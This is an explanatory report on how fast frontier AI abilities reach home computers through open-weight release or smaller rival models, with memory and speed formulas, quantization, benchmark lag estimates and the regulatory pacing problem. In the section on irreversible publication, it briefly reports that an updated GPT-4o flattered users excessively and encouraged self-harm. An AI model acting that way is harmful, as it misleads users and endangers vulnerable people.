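# How fast frontier AI reaches ordinary computers, and how fast governments respond

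## Two routes from a frontier model to ordinary computers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Companies train these models in data centres, and most people use them over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, puts the cost of developing a leading one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Abilities that first appear in frontier models tend to turn up later in models that anyone can download, and later still in models small enough for a gaming computer, a laptop or a phone. To respond, governments have to notice what a new ability makes possible, decide whether to act, write a rule and enforce it. Whether they have time depends on how long the ability takes to reach home computers and on which of two routes it takes.

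### Weights and the machines that run them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as numbers and produces new text through billions of multiplications and additions. The learned numbers it multiplies by are called weights. "Parameters" also covers a few other learned numbers, but people use the two words interchangeably. Training sets the weights and accounts for most of the spending. The result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the file contains 32 billion numbers. Anyone who has the file can run, study and alter the model.

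The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model, which runs on the developer's or a partner's servers. The operator can monitor how customers use it or cut them off. With an open-weight model, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. That matters a good deal for science but much less for this report, because a person needs only the weights to use a model or change its behaviour.

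Which models a computer can run depends mainly on its memory, because it has to keep the parameters where it can read them quickly. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter. Home users often reduce this to about four through a form of compression called quantization, which lowers the model's quality somewhat. At four bits, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte, and the software needs some additional memory. The figures below are rough.

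| Hardware | Usual memory | Largest model that fits at four bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 6 to 16 GB, shared with everything else on the phone | a few billion parameters |
| Laptop | 16 to 32 GB, also shared | about 15 to 40 billion |
| Single gaming card | 8 to 32 GB on the card itself | about 10 to 50 billion |
| Workstation | 48 GB to several hundred | about 80 billion to several hundred billion |

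NVIDIA's RTX 5090 is the top gaming graphics card. It has 32 GB of memory, which *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) uses as the yardstick for a home machine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put its price at under $2,500 in August 2025. Workstations cost several times as much and barely count as ordinary computers.

### Porting and matching

On the porting route, a developer publishes its model's weights and other people make that same model run on smaller or different hardware. Volunteers convert the file to the format that popular home software reads, quantize it, check that it still works and upload the result. This takes hours or days because nobody has to train a new model. For example, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, on the day it announced the model, and the smaller of the two versions runs in 16 GB of memory (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding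 Delay?*). Someone with a good laptop could therefore have had it working that evening.

But that small version was not a frontier model. Epoch AI lists it at 62 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI released the same week, scored 85 percent. Volunteers can port models quickly, but the models they can port to a laptop are usually well short of the best.

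In the matching route, the developer of a closed model never publishes its weights, but months later somebody else, often a rival company, trains and publishes a smaller model that does about as well. OpenAI released o1 as a closed model in December 2024. In July 2025 the South Korean laboratory LG AI Research published EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model. In Epoch AI's figures, o1 scores 75 on GPQA-Diamond and EXAONE scores 74; on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they score 84 and 82. At 16 bits per weight, EXAONE needs 64 GB of memory, too much for any gaming card, but at four bits it needs about 16 GB, half of what an RTX 5090 has. Test performance close to o1's therefore reached a home computer in a little over seven months.

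People easily confuse the two routes, and model names add to the confusion. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its large R1 model in January 2025, it also published six small models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a version of Qwen, a smaller model from Alibaba, that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. A user who ran it on a gaming card might well have said that R1 was running at home. But the ability had moved to a different model, as on the matching route, even though R1 itself was open and both models were released on the same day.

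A regulator can prevent or delay the whole porting route with a rule that binds the frontier developer, because that developer decides whether to publish its model. On the matching route, the decision belongs to whoever trains the later model, perhaps in another country and under other laws. Commey writes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. A closed model could also be stolen, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

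### Two lags

Each comparison needs a separate measure. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model of any size matching it. The consumer lag is the time between a frontier model reaching that level and a model that runs on commodity hardware matching it. Commodity hardware means the phones, laptops, desktops and single gaming cards that shops sell to the public.

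Suppose a closed model is the first to reach a given level on a test, on date C. The first open-weight model of any size reaches it on date W, and the first model that fits a home machine reaches it on date H. The open-weight lag is then W − C, and the consumer lag is H − C. Every model that a person can run at home is also an open-weight model, except for those that some phone makers build into their devices without publishing the weights. Leaving those aside, H can't come before W, so the consumer lag is at least as long as the open-weight lag. The difference, H − W, is the time it takes to fit an already downloadable ability into a model small enough for a home machine, and it can be long. Osman forecast in 2026 that one RTX 5090 would offer the ability of GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model that anyone could already download, in roughly 18 months.

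Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open-weight lag at about four months in the first part of 2026, and published estimates put the consumer lag at six to twelve months in 2025. Both figures depend on what counts as matching a frontier model. EXAONE fell a point or two short of o1. If matching requires an equal score, the lag is two weeks longer on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of several tests, where a small Qwen model passed o1. On GPQA-Diamond, none of the small models that Epoch AI listed up to early August 2025 had equalled o1. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag may be somewhat longer in everyday work than on the tests.

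### Dates on each side

A model's "release" can mean several different dates. Commey proposes recording four for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and deployment by a particular kind of user. Some of these may coincide, as the announcement and the publication of the weights did for gpt-oss. For Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, hosted access began at the announcement in July 2026 and the weights followed eleven days later.

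The date of deployment differs from one user to the next. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use. Even at four bits per weight, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, as much as the combined memory of about 44 top gaming cards. A cloud company could therefore deploy the model within days of downloading it, but a household could not deploy it. According to Commey, what a small hospital or a national laboratory can run likewise depends on its memory and chips, the work of fitting the model into existing systems, and whether anyone has made a smaller derivative.

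Government action also divides into stages: noticing, deciding, making a rule and enforcing it. Noticing happens when a public body has evidence of the new ability, from its own tests, a developer's report or an incident. Deciding happens when people with the authority to act settle on a response, which may be to do nothing. Making a rule ends when a binding text takes effect, often well after its adoption. Enforcing begins when an authority applies the text to an actual company or person. A law can be in force for years before anyone enforces it, so the date on a statute is a poor measure of when behaviour had to change. The date can also be too late, because existing laws against fraud and computer intrusion already cover much of what a person might do with a downloaded model.

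Both sets of dates bear on the preparation window, the time defenders and institutions have between an ability appearing in closed models and becoming freely downloadable. The window is as long as the open-weight lag for that ability, but the usable part is shorter because preparation can begin only once somebody notices the ability.

### Why publication is hard to reverse

The date a model's weights go online matters more than its other release dates because it marks the only release that the developer cannot undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for every user. The larger gpt-oss model, which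 is open-weight, had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenAI could not recall any of those copies.

A company that hosts a model can monitor use, limit how much each customer gets, revoke an account, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that somebody downloads. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety training, quantize it for cheaper machines and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Filters that sit outside the model are even easier to remove, because the user can choose not to run them. Licences do little to restore the developer's control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes,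 which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

Some control remains after a model is released. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to a determined person, who can look for a copy elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Size also limits misuse for now. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse lies mostly with well-resourced actors. This limit weakens as smaller models catch up, which is why the consumer lag matters to anyone worried about misuse.

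Tse and colleagues also call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can take them back after that. Several of them work at Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, so the point does not come from opponents of openness. They are equally firm that the benefits come from the same property. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, researchers can examine a model's internals, and users don't have to worry that a supplier will withdraw the product.

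### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

People worried about law falling behind technology long before language models existed. This lag is usually called the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a book of work from a project at Arizona State University. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that the gap is growing both because technology is speeding up and because legislatures deadlock, agencies get stuck in procedure and courts take years. He expects some problems to fall under obsolete rules and others to have no meaningful oversight at all.

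American food law shows how a rule can become outdated. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. Courts can be slow too. In 2001, federal appeals judges ruling on Microsoft were considering conduct from six years before, which they said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Cases like these show that law can fall badly behind, but they do not give a typical rate, and someone looking for statutes that aged well would find those too.

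Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the 2011 book, considers whether the gap is inevitable and people should simply get used to it. He answers that law works by applying principles to facts, so officials who misunderstand the facts will apply even good principles badly.

The Collingridge dilemma is about knowledge more than speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls nearly the same problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may produce useless rules if they act before the evidence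 is in, or let serious harm happen if they wait.

A parliament that could pass a law in a week would solve the pacing problem but still face the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to put in the law. Open weights make the second half worse. Collingridge had in mind technologies that become expensive to change once people have built their lives and businesses around them. The developer of an open-weight model loses control over existing copies at the first download, possibly before anyone depends on the model. It is still possible to control what people do with the copies, but this is expensive and slow, as he described.

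Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct afterwards. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with these remedies. By that test, withholding weights seems better than publishing them, because a developer can always open a closed model later. But Collingridge also warned against relying on any single technology, and preferred systems made of many small units to those made of a few very large ones. That seems to favour open models over three or four companies running everything from their own data centres. Staged release, in which a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it as problems come to light, partly satisfies both demands. However, it works only for the developer's own model, and only until someone else publishes one as good.

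## Why abilities that needed a data centre come to fit on a home machine

Whether a home machine can run a model depends on speed as well as memory, and two rough formulas settle most cases.

### Memory and speed

The memory formula is:

memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory for the conversation

A 32-billion-parameter model at four bits per weight needs 16 GB, since 32 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 16 billion bytes.

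On an RTX 5090 that leaves 16 GB for the working memory. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three quarters of an English word. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step, the software stores a set of numbers for each token. In a common design for a model this size, 64 layers each store 2,048 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number that makes about 262 kilobytes a token, so a conversation of roughly 60,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, fills the 16 GB. Storing the numbers in eight bits doubles the limit. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) cites tests in which eight-bit storage preserved more than 99 percent of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

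The speed formula is:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To produce each token, the processor has to fetch every weight it will use from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*, a product page from the computer builder Puget Systems, lists the card's memory bandwidth as 1,790 GB a second. At that rate, a card that reads 16 GB of weights for each token can produce at most about 110 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. Actual speeds are lower, partly because the processor also has to read the conversation's working memory.

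The ceiling applies to one user because a data centre can fetch a weight once and apply it to many customers' tokens in the same pass, while a home user has nobody to share the fetch with. The electricity is still cheap. A million tokens at full speed take about two and a half hours, and the card draws at most 575 watts, so they use about 1.5 kilowatt-hours. That costs about 17 cents at the American commercial rate that Knoop and Holtmann use. Running costs are therefore only a minor obstacle to using strong models on home machines, and the main one is memory.

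Kimi K3 is far over the limit. The formula gives a size of 1.4 terabytes, which would need 44 cards, but the file is larger because four-bit formats also store scaling factors and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would need 49 cards. These would cost about $98,000 at $2,000 each and draw up to 28 kilowatts, as much as fourteen electric heaters.

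### Quantization

Quantization works by rounding. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a four-bit number only 16. The software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scaling factor for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest value that four bits can express. If a block's scaling factor is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. Each weight is slightly wrong, but the model adds up thousands of products at a time and many of the errors cancel. Better methods find the weights that affect the output most and rescale them so that rounding changes them less.

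Knoop and Holtmann tested models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Compared with 16 bits, NVIDIA's four-bit format lowered quality by 2 to 4 percent, cut energy use by 41 percent, and let the cards produce 1.6 times as many tokens. The speed formula would allow a fourfold gain for one user, but the test served many requests at once, when fetching weights matters less. Knoop and Holtmann had also decided in advance to reject any format that lost more than 2 to 4 percentage points, so the quality figure partly reflects this cut-off. Standard benchmarks mostly consist of short questions, so they are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps, where small errors can build up.

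Reducing weights from 16 bits to four cuts memory to a quarter, but a saving that large can't be repeated. Going from four bits to two would save at most another half, usually with a much larger loss of quality. Volunteers have tried something close to this with Kimi K3. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the model at 2.5 bits per weight so that it fits on one server with eight H200 accelerators. By the memory formula, it still needs at least 875 GB, or 28 gaming cards.

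Developers have also begun to round models to four bits before releasing them. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in four-bit form in November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). For Kimi K3, the company simulated four-bit rounding during the later stages of training so that the model learned to work with it. This should protect quality better than rounding afterwards. Home users who download the file can't easily shrink it fourfold, however, because the developer has already done so.

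### Mixture-of-experts designs

A conventional, "dense" model uses every weight to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights among many small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 at a time. About 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, less than 4 percent, are active for any one token.

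The other experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need them. The memory formula therefore uses total parameters, while the speed formula uses active parameters. On a hypothetical card with the RTX 5090's bandwidth and unlimited memory, a dense model of Kimi K3's size would have to read 1.4 terabytes per token and could generate at most 1.3 tokens a second. Kimi K3 reads about 52 GB per token, which raises the limit to 34 tokens a second, fast enough to use.

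Software can leave the experts on disk and fetch them as needed, but a fast home drive reads perhaps 10 GB a second, so each token would take around five seconds and a thousand-token answer nearly an hour and a half. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory speeds this up somewhat.

Mixture-of-experts helps more on a laptop, which may have plenty of memory but reads it slowly. If a laptop reads memory at 100 GB a second, a dense 32-billion-parameter model at four bits can't exceed 6 tokens a second. A model of the same total size with 3 billion active parameters could reach about 65. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model uses this kind of design.

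The idle parameters are useful too. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how many obscure facts models could recall and found that total parameter count predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameter count did. A developer who kept only the active parameters would lose much of the model's factual knowledge.

### Distillation and better training

Distillation produces a small model that is good for its size. A developer sends a large set of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers, often with the reasoning written out. The developer discards the answers that fail a check and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the rest token by token. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carries more information per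 example. Paid access to the teacher's answers is enough without the weights, so a closed model can serve as a teacher even without its owner's consent.

It is hard to tell how much of the shrinkage comes from distillation. Li looked for traces of it by comparing wrong answers, since models from unrelated companies almost never make the same mistake about an obscure fact. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was paired in turn with GPT-4o and with a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 36 to 50 percent of the time. That pattern fits Baidu having trained ERNIE on several other models' outputs, though many of these comparisons include few shared mistakes.

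However, *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared several compressed models with their originals and found that distillation and pruning (deleting parts of a network) usually lowered ability per parameter. A compressed model can take less computing power to run than its original and still be less capable than a model of its size could be. The comparison predates distilled models trained on long written-out reasoning, such as those DeepSeek published with R1, so it may understate what distillation does now.

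The rest comes from better training, through cleaner data, improved network designs and longer training runs. A standard approximation puts the computation needed to train a dense model at 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. A developer can therefore halve the model, double the text and use the same amount of computation. The smaller model may score a little lower than the larger model would have, but everybody who runs it needs half the memory.

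*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability fell about sixfold each year. The study combined about 40 benchmarks into one scale of ability, placed some 200 models on it, and separated the gains due to better methods from those due to more computation. The estimate covers only training, and developers can use the saving to train a bigger model. Home computers benefit only when someone uses it to train a small one.

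Price data capture some of the same progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running each model through a benchmark, and how the cost of reaching a given score changed.

### How fast the shrinkage goes

| Quantity | Change per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed for a given score | about 12 times fewer | Xiao and colleagues |
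| Computation needed to train to a given ability | about 6 times less | Ho and colleagues |
| Price of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times lower | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The part of that price fall due to better methods | about 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Obscure facts recalled by a model of a given size | no measurable change | Li |

The estimate by Xiao and colleagues is the most directly relevant to what fits on a home machine. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is how large a reference model would have to be to perform equally well. They calculated it by training a family of small reference models and working out how performance on test questions depends on size. If a 4-billion-parameter model does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 2.

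They plotted 29 open base models, meaning models before any training as assistants, and fitted a line to the best density reached at each date:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A came to about 0.007, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.007, or 99 days. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, roughly equalled Mistral-7B, which was four months older and nearly three times as large. The team later extended the analysis to 51 models released up to April 2025 and got a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That is an increase of about 11 times a year.

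This figure may be optimistic for several reasons. The line follows the best models rather than typical ones. The largest model in the reference family had 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of anything much bigger is an extrapolation. All five benchmarks were old and public by 2024, which gave developers time to tune for them, and the paper warns that other tests would give a different rate. Some of the people who proposed the law also build small models for phones and laptops.

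Li's more specific objection is that a model can use a general method for solving equations on any equation, but has to store the founding year of a particular museum because nothing else implies it. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store two to four bits of fact per parameter. On that estimate, a 32-billion-parameter model has room for at most 8 to 16 GB of facts, however good its training.

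To test this, Li put 1,400 factual questions, on subjects from capital cities to the specialities of little-known computer scientists, to open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose very consistently with model size. Among models of the same size, newer ones gained only about 0.1 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would have implied 1.3 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test that relies on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

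Li's work has serious flaws, but they don't change this result. Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They flagged 9 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and found an undisclosed scoring rule that inflated small models' scores. Correcting for both cut Li's widely shared estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, which they took as a sign that the method can't reliably estimate size at all. But factual recall at a fixed size stayed flat in every variation they tried. They say this doesn't refute the densing law for reasoning or coding, though they also call the original densing paper "very suspect" without explaining why.

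A model running on a gaming graphics card can match last year's best models on reasoning tests and still contain much less factual knowledge. It can make up some of the difference by searching the web or a stored library, but what it finds fills its working memory.

Prices are harder to interpret because they depend on computing costs and competition as well as on the model. Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest price offered for each model at various dates between April 2024 and October 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on the test, since a model with a low price per token may use many tokens. They then fitted an equation in which the logarithm of the cost depends on the score and the date, and the date term gives the yearly fall in cost for a given score. To isolate the effect of better methods, they repeated this for open-weight models, which any company can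 host and which therefore sell close to cost, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall in cost was about a factor of 3 a year.

The rate of decline varied widely around the average. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7 for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may explain the difference. If mixture-of-experts designs explain much of it, the fall in prices overstates what home users gain, because these designs reduce the computation per token but not the memory required. Their coding data, from SWE-bench Verified, are inconclusive because there are only 21 price points and the margin of error includes no progress at all.

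### What home hardware adds

Gaming cards have improved much more slowly than the models. The top card's memory rose from 24 GB to 32 GB when the RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090 (CG Channel, *NVIDIA unveils GeForce RTX 5090, 5080, 5070 Ti and 5070 GPUs*). The launches were just over two years apart, so memory grew by about 14 percent a year. Memory bandwidth rose by 78 percent (HotHardware, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*). The newer card can also calculate directly with four-bit numbers, which makes quantized models run faster.

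Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given score would have fallen about two-hundredfold between those launches. Even if the true drop was only twentyfold, nearly all of the change in what a home machine can do came from better models. A card bought in early 2025 can therefore do more now than when it was new, without its owner buying anything else.

Home hardware compares better with data-centre hardware on price than on size. Knoop and Holtmann put the RTX 5090, a gaming card, at about $2,000 and the H100, a data-centre accelerator, at $25,000 or more. But gaming cards use memory chips from the same few manufacturers that supply data centres, so home buyers also pay more when those chips are scarce.

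### Forces pushing the other way

The model size needed for a given ability is falling, but developers keep building larger models to reach new abilities. DeepSeek's V3, published in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 with 1 trillion in July 2025, Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, thought it might be the largest open-weight model ever. A year later, Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) lists two other large models, a 2.4-trillion-parameter one that Alibaba previewed three days after Moonshot's announcement and a 975-billion-parameter one from the American company Thinking Machines.

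File sizes have grown less than parameter counts because weights are now stored in fewer bits. Kimi K2 was a 959 GB download at close to eight bits per weight, and Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB at about four, so the file grew by 63 percent while the parameters nearly tripled. Lower precision can't offset further parameter growth unless developers find a way to train good models at two bits.

Efficiency gains do not automatically go to small models, either. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that the model's new design turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's did. Moonshot used the improvement to build a bigger and stronger model, so somebody else has to decide that a 30-billion-parameter version is worth training.

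The densing law gives a rough idea of how much the growth matters. If the size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months, the wait until a large model's ability fits at home is:

months ≈ 3.5 × log₂(parameters of the large model ÷ parameters that fit)

An RTX 5090 holds about 50 billion parameters at four bits. Kimi K2 has about 20 times that many, which implies a wait of about 15 months before a model of equal ability fits on the card. Kimi K3 has about 56 times as many, which implies about 20 months. These estimates are probably too long for reasoning tests, because a dense model could equal a mixture-of-experts model with fewer total parameters, and they are far too short for factual recall. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of the ratio, nearly tripling the size of the leading model adds only five months, and a gaming card with twice the memory would save only three and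 a half.

Long tasks are harder to fit on a home machine. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark, with no adjustment for the score, stayed flat or rose despite the fall in prices, because people moved to larger models that reason for longer. On a home machine, extra reasoning takes more time and memory. An RTX 5090 running the 32-billion-parameter model from the first example would need at least two and a half hours to produce a million tokens of output. If the model had to keep all million tokens in its context, the working memory alone would take up 262 GB.

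New designs reduce this memory use a good deal. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 93 layers in Kimi K3, of which 69 summarise the conversation in a fixed amount of memory and only 24 keep a record that grows with every token. The same mix in the 32-billion-parameter model would cut 262 GB to about 68 GB, still twice the card's total memory. Users can't simply discard Kimi K3's earlier reasoning to save space, because the model needs it handed back at each turn, and Moonshot warns that output quality may otherwise become highly unstable.

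Several agents running at once can share one set of weights, but each needs working memory for its own conversation. Moonshot describes a job in which more than 20 copies of Kimi K3 worked in parallel to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. With the conventional design, twenty agents on a single RTX 5090 would have room for about 3,000 tokens each, or a little over 2,000 words.

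## Benchmark estimates of the delay

A model's size and a gaming card's memory suggest how long an ability should take to reach a home computer. Researchers estimate the actual delay by comparing the dates when different models first reached the same benchmark score.

### The consumer-hardware study of 2025

The estimate of six to twelve months for the consumer lag comes from an August 2025 study by Epoch AI. To set a size limit for models, Epoch AI assumed four-bit weights that take up 0.54 bytes each (including scaling factors), about 7 GB of working memory for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for other software. On those assumptions, an RTX 4090 can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion. Epoch AI set the cut-offs at 28 billion and 40 billion.

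The limits on model size are cautious for short conversations. Many current models need only about 1 GB of working memory for 8,000 tokens in eight-bit storage, which would leave room for about 50 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. But reasoning models write long answers, and at 20,000 tokens Epoch AI's allowance for working memory grows to about 16 GB, half of the card's memory.

Epoch AI then compared the best home-sized models with the best frontier models on four measures. Three were GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the Artificial Analysis index. The fourth was LM Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the frontier scores and another to the home-sized scores, then calculated the average time gap between the lines.

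| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the close agreement among those three is less impressive than it looks.

A model's lag is the time from the release of the first frontier model that scored at least as high to the model's own release. For EXAONE 4.0 on GPQA-Diamond, that frontier model was o1, released on 5 December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 came out 222 days (7.3 months) later, which is almost exactly the average lag for that benchmark.

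Other models give less tidy answers. For gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, released on 5 August 2025, the same calculation with Epoch AI's scores gives four quite different lags:

| Measure | Score of gpt-oss-20b | First frontier model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 49 | o1 (52), December 2024 | 8.0 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 62 | o1-mini (62), September 2024 | 10.7 months |
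| MMLU-Pro | 74 | GPT-4o (74), May 2024 | 14.8 months |
| LM Arena | 1,330 | GPT-4o (1,343), May 2024 | 14.8 months |

Better small models existed at the time, so these lags are longer than the actual consumer lag. Still, the choice of test nearly doubles the estimated lag for a single model.

The average lag on LM Arena is long partly because it includes earlier years, when the gap was wider. Home-sized models were gaining about 125 rating points a year, compared with about 80 for frontier models. By the end of July 2025, the best home-sized model in the data, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, had a rating of 1,382. The first frontier model to score higher was again o1, 236 days earlier, a lag of under eight months.

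Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, which works against mixture-of-experts designs. It thinks the lag would be modestly shorter for users who accept slower answers or harsher quantization in order to run larger models. The study's scores, however, make the lag look shorter than it is, because most came from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision versions on company servers, while home users run four-bit copies. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the resulting loss at 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The frontier gained 17 points on an earlier version of that index between December 2024 and August 2025, so the loss adds very roughly a month to the lag.

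### The open-weight lag

For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

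In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline rounded this to "around 3 months". The average gap in ability was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely between models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini, while DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4.

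Epoch AI repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. This is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had also changed its method.

In its newer method, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it draws many random samples of the benchmark results and recalculates the scores from each. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is lenient, and a model with few test results can pass it more easily than a well-tested model with the same score, because its score is more uncertain.

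If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag becomes six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to gain 8. Six months is therefore a better estimate than four of how long an open model takes to match the frontier, which is what most people want to know.

The Artificial Analysis index tends to give shorter lags. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) traced 23 open-weight models that each set a new open-model record on that index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.4. But on the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored more than four points below GPT-5.4 and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released 210 days before GLM-5.2. This puts the model's lag on the ECI at 6.9 months.

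### Public and private tests

Both indexes rely heavily on public benchmarks. A developer can train a model on questions much like those in a public benchmark, which is harder when the questions are private.

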